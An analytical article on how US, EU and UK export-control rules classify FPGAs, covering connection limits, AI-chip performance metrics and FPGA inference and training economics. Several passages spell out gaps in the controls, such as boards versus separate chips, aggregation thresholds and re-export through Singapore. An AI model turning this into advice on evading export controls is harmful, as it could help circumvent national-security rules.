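Paragraph a.2 covers chips rated to work above 125°C, below −55°C, or across the whole range between the two, which is the traditional range for US military electronics. A chip rated from −40°C to 125°C meets none of these criteria, even though it would work in many weapons. The paragraph exempts chips designed for civil cars and trains. Coverage depends on the manufacturer's rating, so a part that would survive at −55°C but was never tested and sold for that temperature is not covered. Two chips with the same circuitry may differ only in their certification, and manufacturers can charge a great deal for the testing.

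### When an FPGA becomes a military item

The paragraphs above classify an FPGA by what it could do, but once someone has programmed it, the classification can depend on the function it performs.

Paragraph f of ECCN 3A611 covers programmable chips "programmed for" items in the "600 series". BIS licenses these military items, while the State Department licenses the weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. Loading an otherwise uncontrolled FPGA with the configuration for a 600-series military radio therefore makes it a military item. Chips programmed for minor military parts, such as fans and joysticks, fall into a lower category.

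A similar rule applies to circuit boards. A board comes under 3A611.g if its layout was specially designed for a 600-series item, even if every chip on the board is an ordinary commercial part. The exporter has to assess only the layout.

The Munitions List covers certain custom chips and certain electronics qualified for use in space. Another Commerce entry, 9A515, covers some radiation-hardened circuits specially designed for defence articles, military items or spacecraft. So a company selling a hardened FPGA for a satellite has to check more than 3A001.a.1. It also has to work out what the chip was designed for, and possibly which department regulates its export.

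If an FPGA that would fall under a.7 or a.14 is "unalterably programmed" for a specific function in other equipment, it instead takes that equipment's classification. This could apply to FPGAs that store their configuration permanently by burning connections into the chip. It would not normally apply to the more common kind that reloads its configuration at every start, because the next owner could load a different one.

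### The lower tier

FPGAs that fall below the 3A001 limits may still come under 3A991, which has much lighter controls. Paragraph d covers programmable chips with between 200 and 700 inputs/outputs. Paragraph p covers any chip, including an FPGA, that can perform at least 8 trillion operations a second (8 TOPS) or move at least 150 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary working memory.

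The calculation for the 8 TOPS limit counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. A DSP slice that completes one such pair per cycle at 500 megahertz does a billion operations a second, so an FPGA would need 8,000 of these slices to reach the limit. The data limit of 150 gigabytes a second counts both directions, so it is equivalent to 600 Gb/s each way. An FPGA that reached this limit through its transceivers alone would already be over the 500 Gb/s limit in a.7.

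FPGAs below all of these limits are usually EAR99.

### Where each class can go

| Classification | Which FPGAs | Where a licence is needed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A001.a.7, a.14 | Many connections, or fast converters with processing | China and other countries marked for national security in column 2 of the country chart | GBS; LVS up to $5,000; STA |
| 3A001.a.2 | Rated for extreme temperatures | The same countries | The same exceptions |
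| 3A001.a.1 | Radiation-hardened | The same countries; nearly everywhere if hardened against total dose and usable in missiles | GBS only for chips hardened against bursts; LVS unless missile controls apply |
| 3A991 | 200 to 700 inputs/outputs, 8 TOPS, or 150 gigabytes a second | A few countries under anti-terrorism controls | No GBS or LVS |
| 3A611.f | Programmed for a 600-series military item | Nearly everywhere | Fewer, with stricter conditions |

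The table leaves out the blanket licence requirement for Russia and the rules that depend on who the buyer is and how the chip will be used. A 3A991 chip can go to an ordinary factory in China without a licence, but may need one to go to a Chinese military supplier.

GBS is the most important licence exception for FPGAs. It allows exports without a licence to Country Group B, a long list of countries that includes Singapore and Malaysia but not China. GBS has no limit on value, so LVS, which covers the same countries, adds practically nothing for an a.7 or a.14 chip.

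Exporting an XCZU47DR to Shenzhen therefore requires a licence, which BIS almost always refuses, according to 快科技. But a distributor can ship hundreds of them to a commercial buyer in Singapore without one. That buyer would need permission under American law to send them on to China, so keeping them out of China depends largely on whether the buyer obeys that law.

### From counting gates to counting connections

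The limits used to be very different. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3*, as it stood in 2001, applied a.7 to any programmable chip with one of three characteristics:

- more than 30,000 usable gates, counted as if the chip were built from simple two-input gates
- a typical delay of less than 0.4 nanoseconds for a signal to pass through a gate
- a toggle frequency above 133 megahertz, meaning that a circuit element could switch more than 133 million times a second

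The Xilinx XC2V1000, the chip in the missile that hit the Okhmatdyt hospital, was well over the 2001 gate limit. It has 11,520 logic cells, so it would exceed that limit if each cell did the work of just 2.6 two-input gates. A four-input lookup table, the kind in this chip, replaces three such gates even when it only checks whether all four of its inputs are on, and each cell also has a flip-flop. But the chip meets neither of today's tests for a.7, because it has no high-speed transceivers and only about 430 user inputs/outputs in its largest package. A standard version now belongs in 3A991, although a version rated from −55°C to 125°C would still come under 3A001.a.2.

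The US now controls a much narrower range of FPGAs than it did in 2001, but it has tightened the rules on selling them to civilian buyers in rival countries. In 2001, a.7 chips qualified for a licence exception called CIV, which let exporters send them to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence. BIS abolished CIV through a rule published in April 2020, so exporters now need a licence for civilian buyers in these countries as well as military ones.

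The limits on connections have gone up. In an undated question on Intel's support site, *Serial Transceiver Data Rates for Export Control reason*, Altera_Forum quoted an EU transceiver limit of 200 Gb/s, two-fifths of the present one. The limit of 700 inputs/outputs was in use by 2021, when a Singaporean order included it. A customer with the username JosephBenedict quoted that order on the same site when asking about a small Altera chip in a 256-pin package. Singapore is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it had adopted the same wording.

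### Why connections, and what this leaves out

The regulations don't explain why a.7 counts connections, but the weaknesses of the old limits suggest some reasons.

FPGAs don't contain gates in the usual sense, so any gate count is an estimate. A lookup table might replace one gate in one design and ten in another, and manufacturers counted differently. Pin and transceiver counts are unambiguous and listed in the chip's datasheet. The old limits also went out of date quickly. Gate delay and toggle frequency depend largely on the manufacturing process, so each new process pushed even the smallest and cheapest chips over the limits. The small radio filter described earlier runs at 400 megahertz, three times the 2001 limit. Pin counts grow much more slowly, because each pin needs physical space on the package.

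Connections are also a reasonable measure of how useful an FPGA is for large radars, because they limit how many antennas' signals it can combine, however much logic it has. If a radar digitises the signal from each antenna at 14 bits per sample and 400 million samples a second, each antenna produces 5.6 Gb/s, and a chip at the 500 Gb/s limit could take in signals from about 89 antennas.

But much military work needs a lot of arithmetic on little data. Take a hypothetical FPGA with 4,000 DSP slices running at 500 megahertz, 600 inputs/outputs and 15 transceivers at 32 Gb/s. It can do 2 trillion multiplications a second, enough for 78 copies of the earlier filter. Its transceivers total 480 Gb/s, so it is not an a.7 chip, and it does not reach 8 TOPS. It comes under 3A991 only because it has 600 inputs/outputs, and it could go to most buyers in China without a licence. A chip like this would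 suit a jammer or a missile's navigation unit, which have only a few antennas or sensors. Engineers could also build a larger radar by dividing the antennas among several such chips, though this would add size, power use and delay.

The largest FPGAs rarely escape the controls, because manufacturers give them enough connections to supply all their logic with data. The main gap is in the middle of the range, and it is probably partly deliberate, because mid-range FPGAs are used in huge numbers of base stations and factory machines.

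### The European and British lists

The EU's version of 3A001.a.7 comes from the same Wassenaar text and has the same two limits. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records only editorial changes and a new cross-reference in that paragraph. The EU's dual-use list has no general equivalent of 3A991, but an annex from the Council of the EU (2025) describes programmable chips with 200 to 700 inputs/outputs in nearly the same words as 3A991.

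The big difference is 3A502.i, the entry that the EU added on its own in 2025. It brings back a limit on logic capacity, in a form that avoids the old arguments about gates. According to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), the exporter counts the inputs of every lookup table in all the programmable chips on a board or in a piece of equipment. The product needs a licence if the total is 1,800,000 or more. The Commission's example is a board with two FPGAs, each with 150,000 six-input tables:

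2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

This covers some products that a.7 misses, such as a board with plenty of logic but few fast links. It applies to "electronic assemblies", modules and equipment, but not to FPGAs sold as separate chips. A German company could therefore need a licence to export a finished board to China but not to export the two FPGAs on it, if neither chip reached the limits in a.7 or any other entry. A buyer able to design its own board could order the chips instead. The American entries for FPGAs have no such capacity limit, so a US exporter could ship the same board without a licence under these technical rules.

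Britain's older FPGA controls should match the American and European ones, since they come from the EU list. How closely Britain follows the newer entries is less certain. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU's additions, reported that Britain would adopt similar controls. A British exporter of FPGA boards would need to check the current British list for a capacity limit, because an FPGA that a.7 does not control might still need a licence.

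## How the limits for AI chips apply to FPGAs

ECCN 3A090, the US export control entry for AI chips, can also cover FPGAs. A note in the eCFR text lists field-programmable logic devices alongside GPUs, neural processors and custom chips. The entry's limits depend on how much arithmetic a chip can do, not on the pins and transceivers that matter under 3A001.a.7.

An FPGA with enough arithmetic to approach these limits probably has enough transceivers to need a licence for China already. Coming under 3A090 as well would mostly restrict exports to other countries. The GBS exception, which lets a.7 FPGAs go to Singapore and Malaysia, does not cover 3A090. Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, AI chips need a licence for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. According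 to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored an earlier licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and the Gulf states.

### Total processing performance

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations, as under 3A991.p. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up the TPP of each. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

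Including the bit length in total processing performance (TPP) puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. The regulation gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either way, the TPP is 4,800.

AI models often contain many zeros, and some chips save time by skipping them. Nvidia's headline speeds for its H100 GPU are for matrices in which the chip can skip half the values, which doubles the figures. The regulation instead uses the speed for "dense" matrices, for which the chip does every multiplication.

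### The limits

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. Nearly all logic chips at 16 nanometres and below have them. A chip made with an older, planar process has no applicable die area, so it would presumably fall under the entry only if its TPP reached 4,800.

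| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

A chip with any other combination is outside both paragraphs. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of the H100, to stay within these limits so that it could sell the chip to China. The H20 does 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is below 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below 3.2. The US government still required a licence for the H20, in a letter to Nvidia in April 2025.

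### Three chips compared

AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ VU13P is one of the largest FPGAs that rely on DSP slices for arithmetic. It has 12,288 slices, which run at up to 891 megahertz in the fastest version. Each does one multiply-and-add per cycle, or 10.95 trillion a second for the whole chip. The multiplier in a slice takes one 27-bit number and one 18-bit number, so the bit length is 27:

TPP = 2 × 10.95 × 27 = 591

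AI models on FPGAs more often use 8-bit numbers. Engineers can fit nearly two 8-bit multiplications into one slice, so AMD advertises 38.3 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the VU13P. That rate gives a TPP of only 306. The higher result counts, so the chip is rated at almost twice its 8-bit performance.

Some newer FPGAs also have AI engines, small fixed processors that each do many multiplications at once. AMD's Versal AI Edge VE2802 has 304 of them. Each can do 256 multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 8-bit numbers, at up to 1.3 gigahertz:

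304 × 256 × 1.3 billion = 101.2 trillion a second

TPP of the AI engines = 2 × 101.2 × 8 = 1,619

The chip also has 1,312 DSP slices with 27-bit inputs. At one gigahertz they would add 71, for a total of 1,690. If the AI engines ran at one gigahertz instead of 1.3, the total would be 1,316, which is below 1,600.

Altera instead redesigned the DSP blocks in its Stratix 10 NX for AI. They do up to 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives the chip a TPP of 1,144.

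The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second in its matrix units, which is 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Its die has the same area as the H20's, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4, more than three times the 5.92 limit.

| Chip | TPP | Share of 1,600 | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU13P (DSP slices only) | 591 | 37% | 12% |
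| VE2802 (with AI engines) | 1,690 | 106% | 35% |
| H100 | 15,832 | 990% | 330% |

An H100 has about 27 times the TPP of a VU13P, though the performance ratio can differ on real AI workloads. The VU13P's TPP is far below the 3A090 threshold, but the chip has 128 transceivers that run at up to 32.75 Gb/s each. Their total of 4,192 Gb/s is over eight times the 3A001.a.7 limit, so the chip still needs a licence for export to China.

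The VE2802 has a TPP of 1,690, which is above 1,600, but that alone does not bring it under 3A090. Its density reaches 3.2 only if its applicable die area is 528 square millimetres or less, and 5.92 only if the area is 285 square millimetres or less. Datasheets for FPGAs rarely give the die area, so an exporter would probably have to ask AMD. FPGAs devote much of their area to wires and switches that do no arithmetic, which lowers their density and tends to help keep them below the limits.

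The limits also apply to each chip separately. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards only if they contain a chip that exceeds the limits on its own, so a server with twenty VU13Ps falls outside it despite a combined TPP of 11,820. The EU's newer limit on FPGA boards, by contrast, applies to the board's total.

BIS does add up the performance of separate chips in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s. But the rule covers only chips classified under 3A090 and products that contain them, so a data centre could reach the same total with a little over 20,000 VU13P FPGAs without falling under it. This would be a very expensive way to obtain computing power, which limits the gap's practical importance.

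### Counting the multipliers in a reconfigurable chip

The sum for the VU13P includes only its DSP slices. Its lookup tables can form multipliers too, and it has 1,728,000 of them.

The eCFR text tells exporters to calculate MacTOPS at its "maximum value theoretically possible", which suggests that they should count the lookup tables. But the next sentence says that MacTOPS "is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its documents. These two instructions give much the same answer for a GPU, because its number of multipliers is fixed, but they can give very different answers for an FPGA.

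Consider what a true theoretical maximum would involve. A multiplier for numbers of b bits needs very roughly b² lookup tables, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about 64. The VU13P has room for 27,000 of these. If they all ran at 500 megahertz, they would have a TPP of 216. Halving the bit length makes room for four times as many multipliers, and each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP doubles:

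| Bit length | Multipliers | TPP of the lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27,000 | 216 |
| 4 | 108,000 | 432 |
| 2 | 432,000 | 864 |
| 1 | 1,728,000 | 1,728 |

At one bit, the lookup tables alone would take the chip past 1,600. Researchers have used one-bit arithmetic in FPGA circuits for neural networks whose weights are single bits. But these figures are too high because they leave out most of the circuitry that adds up the results, which takes relatively more space at low bit lengths. An engineer also couldn't use every lookup table at full speed, because the design would run out of wires and the chip would overheat. How much to deduct is a matter of judgement, so two competent engineers could calculate different maximums for the same FPGA.

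Using the manufacturer's figure avoids that problem, but the result depends on how the manufacturer counts steps. AMD's overview of the VU13P's family gives a peak of 21.9 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, twice the number used above. The figure assumes a symmetric filter, in which pairs of samples share a weight. The slice can add the two samples first and multiply once, and AMD counts this as two steps. An exporter who used this figure without adjusting it would get a TPP of 1,182.

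AMD has advertised a total of 228 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the VE2802. The AI engines provide about 202 trillion of that, and the DSP slices and general logic provide the rest. Using the total would make the TPP 1,824 instead of 1,690.

An exporter might also argue that lookup tables do not count, because 3A090 adds up the performance of "processing units" and a blank lookup table is not one. The words "programmable to perform" in 3A001.a.14 block a similar argument about blank RFSoCs, but the chip limits in 3A090 lack those words. The argument cannot exempt a whole FPGA, since the notes name programmable logic, but it might exclude the general logic from the sum.

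The most workable reading is to count the fixed multipliers and AI engines, then check whether the manufacturer advertises a higher figure. That puts the VU13P below a TPP of 1,600 and the VE2802 above it, whichever of AMD's figures the exporter uses. The ambiguity would matter for a chip whose fixed circuits give it a TPP of about 1,500, because a generous allowance for general logic could push it over 1,600. The exporter of such a chip would be wise to ask BIS for a classification.

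### The data-centre condition

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 comes under 3A090.a or 3A090.b only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. This condition keeps most gaming GPUs out of the entry, and it can do the same for FPGAs. AMD sells the VE2802 for uses such as cars, robots and medical equipment. If AMD neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, the chip is outside 3A090 whatever its performance density.

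The condition is harder to apply to FPGAs than to most chips, because one design can serve many markets. In 2023 AMD introduced the Alveo V70, an accelerator card for data centres with the same kind of AI engines as the VE2802. A chip on such a card could come under 3A090 while a nearly identical chip for robots did not. Because the condition concerns how the maker designs and markets the chip, it does little to stop a buyer who is willing to build a card from using the robot chip in a server.

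A chip with a TPP above 4,800 comes under 3A090.a even if it is for gaming or industrial use, but the exporter may be able to use one of two exceptions. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) requires the exporter to tell BIS about the sale in advance, while ACA covers some destinations without that step. Both are also available for data-centre chips under 3A090.b, but not for those under 3A090.a. No FPGA discussed here has a TPP near 4,800, so the question for FPGAs is almost always whether a data-centre product exceeds the lower limits.

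### From neural-network chips to performance density

The United States controlled chips for neural networks long before it set performance limits for them. In 2001, the *Commerce Control List* in the Export Administration Regulations had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits" at 3A001.a.9, two paragraphs below the one for FPGAs. The neural-network entry had no performance limit, so in principle all such chips needed a licence for the same destinations, however slow they were. The old CIV licence exception covered FPGAs but not neural-network chips.

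BIS later removed the entry. It would be unworkable today, since almost every new smartphone contains a circuit for running neural networks. It also had little to do with the hardware that became important for AI, because GPUs were graphics chips and an FPGA becomes a neural-network chip only when someone configures it as one.

In October 2022, BIS introduced 3A090, which covered chips that met two conditions. Their processing performance, calculated in much the same way as TPP, had to reach 4,800, and their transfer rate, measured as in 3A991.p, had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS was trying to cover chips that were both powerful and able to transfer data quickly, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly.

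The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre GPU, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It later lowered the H100's transfer rate to make the H800. The H800's processing power was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence because its transfer rate was too low to meet the second condition.

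Large FPGAs, by contrast, had high transfer rates but low processing power. The VU13P's transceivers can move about 1,048 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, well over the 2022 transfer limit, but the chip has only an eighth of the processing power required for the controls to apply.

The original text also divided the processing calculation into four cases. One covered digital units that calculate without executing machine instructions, which describes a DSP slice well. Companies complained that the rule was too complex, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but after consulting its technical advisory committees, it revised 3A090 in October 2023 to simplify the calculations. The revision replaced the four cases with a single formula for "digital processing units",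 which was easier for GPU makers but removed the wording that fitted FPGAs best.

The 2023 revision also replaced the transfer rate in 3A090 with performance density, so slower links could no longer exempt a chip like the H800. The density limit addresses another way round the controls, combining many small chips that each have a modest TPP. Three chips that each have a TPP of 1,600 on a die of 200 square millimetres have a combined TPP of 4,800, but each has a density of 8 and so comes under 3A090.a by itself. A much larger and less efficient chip with the same TPP would escape, because a buyer would need more silicon, electricity and cooling to get the same result. The A100 is slightly over the density limit too, since 4,992 ÷ 826 square millimetres gives 6.04.

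After the 2023 changes, an FPGA with AI engines could come under the entry with a third of the processing power previously required, and with no test of its connections. Only the lower tier, 3A991.p, still has a transfer-rate test. But the density limits and the data-centre condition exclude many FPGAs that would otherwise qualify.

BIS has since changed the notes to 3A090 more than the limits. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to apply a new presumption to advanced chips, and an April 2026 amendment (Federal Register, 2026) postponed one of its deadlines to 31 December 2026. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. It also removed a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a that dated from January 2025 and that BIS had never enforced. None of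 the rule's main changes listed by Morrison Foerster alters the TPP formula or the performance and density limits.

### FPGAs packaged with fast memory

Multipliers are useful only if data reaches them quickly enough. Many AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that usually sit beside the processor in the same package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added HBM to the control list as paragraph 3A090.c, effective December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*).

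Paragraph c applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density", meaning bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or its package, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5 need a licence, but a dedicated exception called HBM covers some of them.

Several FPGAs include high-bandwidth memory. AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ VU37P has two stacks that together provide 460 gigabytes a second. If each stack covers about 92 square millimetres, a typical size for that generation, its bandwidth density is 230 ÷ 92, or 2.5 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Either stack would therefore need a licence for export to China if sold separately.

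Paragraph c does not cover the same stacks when they are part of the FPGA. It exempts a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. It still covers memory permanently attached to a logic chip that only controls access to the memory. Without this rule, a seller could attach a trivial chip to each stack and call the product a processor.

An engineer could configure an FPGA to do nothing except control its memory, but AMD did not design the VU37P for that, so the exemption should still apply. A buyer might also try to remove the memory stacks and reuse them. That would be slow and risky, and would destroy an FPGA worth thousands of dollars to recover a few gigabytes of older memory.

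Fast memory does not raise an FPGA's TPP, though it may let the chip use more of its arithmetic capacity in practice. Memory bandwidth does affect the review of some licence applications for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The VU37P has about a fourteenth of that bandwidth.

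## Whether FPGAs can replace restricted AI chips

A buyer who can't get GPUs could use FPGAs to run a trained language model. With a small model and one user at a time, the FPGAs might use less electricity than a GPU. But training a large model would take so many FPGAs that few buyers would consider it.

### What limits inference and training

Inference means running a trained model, and for a language model it has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt together, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can do arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token it has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once before moving on. Memory bandwidth therefore sets the limit:

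maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, all of which must be read from memory to generate each token for a single user. AMD gives the memory bandwidth of the Alveo V80, a data-centre card built around a large FPGA, as 820 gigabytes a second, enough for 51 tokens a second. NVIDIA gives the H100's as 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for 209 tokens a second. For a single user, one H100 therefore matches about four V80s.

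Companies that run chatbots serve many users at once. They group requests into batches, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Beyond a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the limit. AMD's *Versal HBM Series Product Brief* puts the peak for the V80's chip family at 75 trillion 8-bit operations a second. With 8-bit weights, that allows about 46 multiply-and-add steps for each weight the card reads, so a V80 gains little from batches of more than 46 requests. An H100 keeps gaining up to about 295, and with batches that large it does the work of 26 V80s. (These figures ignore the memory traffic that each user's own conversation adds.)

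Training also uses large batches, so arithmetic again matters most, but training needs much more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight: the weight itself, its gradient (which shows how to adjust it) and running averages of past gradients. That comes to 128 gigabytes for the 8-billion-weight model, before counting intermediate results. Two H100s have room for it, but it would fill four V80s. Chips that share the work must also exchange gradients after every step. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs in its server, while the V80's four network ports carry about 200, counting both directions.

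Software is a further obstacle. *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hand-written circuit design for a language model can exceed 100,000 lines of code and that an accelerator often takes one or two years to develop, while new models appear every few months. With the paper's library of ready-made parts, an accelerator for one small model took under two months and about 1,000 lines. Programmers can often get a new model running on a GPU within days.

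### Language models on FPGAs

FPGAs have run AI models in data centres. Microsoft's Project Brainwave used Intel's Stratix 10 FPGAs to run neural networks in real time for Bing search and the Azure cloud, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The project's FPGAs used a number format in which groups of values share an exponent. A descendant of that format is now built into Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

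Yang and colleagues, many of them at the South Korean company HyperAccel, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on AMD's Alveo U55C FPGA card. The card produced 36.8 tokens a second at 67.4 watts, or 0.55 tokens per joule. An Nvidia A40 GPU was about 2.1 times as fast on this model. Averaged across all the models tested with a context of 512 tokens, the A40 was 2.7 times as fast but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. With a context of about 16,000 tokens, the A40 was 4.2 times as fast, and the FPGA's energy advantage nearly disappeared. This is one of the fairer comparisons because both chips used the same 4-bit weights.

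Zhang and colleagues report a better result for FPGAs. Their Alveo U280 card ran decode for Llama 3.2 1B at 1.64 times the speed of Nvidia's A100, with 3.14 times the energy efficiency. But the FPGA used 4-bit weights and the GPU used 16-bit weights, so the GPU had to read about four times as much data for each token. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports 643 tokens a second at 0.044 joules per token on an FPGA, against 407 tokens a second at 0.403 joules per token on Nvidia's RTX 5090, but the GPU used 32-bit arithmetic and was not in its most energy-efficient configuration.

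*LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the arithmetic by using the FPGA's main strength, its large number of small memories. The method replaces each pair of weights with the closest of 16 standard pairs, and each pair of input values with the closest of 64. The FPGA can then look up the answer in a table of 16 × 64 precomputed results instead of multiplying.

He and colleagues ran Qwen 3 1.7B this way on a V80. The V80 generated text 1.46 times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit numbers, 1.21 times as fast as one using 8-bit numbers and 1.1 times as fast as one using 4-bit numbers. It also produced three to six times as many tokens per joule. The approximation lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.1% to 30.8%. The speed advantage may not last as models grow. He and colleagues estimate that with a 32-billion-weight model the FPGA would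 be only 0.8 times as fast as the A100 using 4-bit numbers.

Some companies already sell FPGAs for this work. Positron, an American start-up, makes a server called Atlas with eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* puts its speed at about 280 tokens a second per user on Llama 3.1 8B, against 180 for a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* lists an Atlas at $175,000 and an eight-GPU H100 server at $309,000.

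These are the company's figures, and its comparison with the H100 server uses batches of only eight requests, which leave most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. The figures make FPGAs a plausible choice for giving quick answers to a few users, but not for running a chatbot with millions of users.

Batching matters a lot to cost, as a rough calculation shows. AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* lists the U55C at $4,747. If the card ran Llama 3.1 8B continuously for four years at 36.8 tokens a second, it would produce 4.6 billion tokens, so the card alone would cost about $1.02 per million tokens. Nvidia cites an April 2026 benchmark in which an H100 ran GPT-OSS-120B for about $0.09 per million tokens. GPT-OSS-120B has 15 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, though it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. The cost on Nvidia's newer B200 was $0.02 per million.

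### Training on FPGAs

Research on training is at a much earlier stage. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The team used an Alveo U50 card and compressed the models enough to train them in under 30 megabytes of on-chip memory. Training used as little as a quarter of the energy that an Nvidia RTX 3090 needed for similarly compressed training. But the largest model had about 23 million weights (93.5 megabytes before compression, at 32 bits per weight), about 1/340 as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

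*NeuronFabric* (2026) describes a design for training a model entirely on one mid-range FPGA. The model has 334,000 weights and learned to imitate Shakespeare, but so far only in a software version of the design. The next step is to run the design on an actual FPGA.

Even if someone solved all the engineering problems, training a large model would take far longer on V80 FPGAs than on the same number of H100s. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, so an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, needs 7.2 × 10^23 operations. If each chip sustained 40% of its peak 16-bit rate, 1,000 H100s would finish in about three weeks and 1,000 V80s in more than three years. The most advanced models need far more computation.

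The methods that help FPGAs with inference are also less useful for training. He et al. can compute their tables in advance because a trained model's weights stay fixed, but training changes the weights at every step. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes leaving training to GPUs and similar chips as the pragmatic choice.

### How many FPGAs would replace 1,000 H100s

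AMD's figure of 75 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the V80's family should apply to the V80 itself, because the card has 10,848 DSP slices, the family's maximum in AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026). Matching 1,000 H100s, at 1,979 trillion each, would take:

1,000 × 1,979 ÷ 75 = about 26,400 V80s

The V80s would cost $251 million at the list price of $9,495 each, not including servers, and would draw 5 megawatts at 190 watts each. The H100s would cost about $39 million, including servers, at the server price Positron quotes, and would draw up to 0.7 megawatts.

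The answer depends heavily on what the buyer wants to match:

| What the V80s match | V80s per H100 | V80s for 1,000 H100s | List price | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | 4,100 | $39 million | 0.8 MW |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 26 | 26,400 | $251 million | 5.0 MW |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 57 | 56,500 | $537 million | 10.7 MW |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 250 MHz | 79 | 79,200 | $752 million | 15.0 MW |

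The two cost about the same per unit of memory bandwidth, which explains why FPGAs do well in tests with one user. Training depends more on the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. The V80's DSP slices have no fast mode for 16-bit numbers, so they process them at the 32-bit rate of 17.5 trillion operations a second.

The last row is closer to what engineers achieve. AMD's peak assumes that every DSP slice runs at full speed, but He and colleagues could run their design at only 250 megahertz. They say this lowers the V80's 8-bit peak to 25 trillion operations per second. Cards running at that speed would probably draw less than their rated power.

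Designs also run out of wiring and logic before they run out of multipliers. Yang and colleagues used only 26% of the U55C's DSP slices, which contain its multipliers, but had to halve the width of one unit because the full-width version would not fit with the rest of the design. GPUs also fall short of their peak performance, but usually by less, because Nvidia has spent years tuning its software.

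Dividing the work among so many cards makes training slower still. In the simplest method, every card keeps a copy of the model, works on its share of the batch and then exchanges gradients for all the weights. With 26 times as many cards, each does much less arithmetic but exchanges nearly as much data, so it spends more of its time waiting. A larger cluster also has more parts that can fail.

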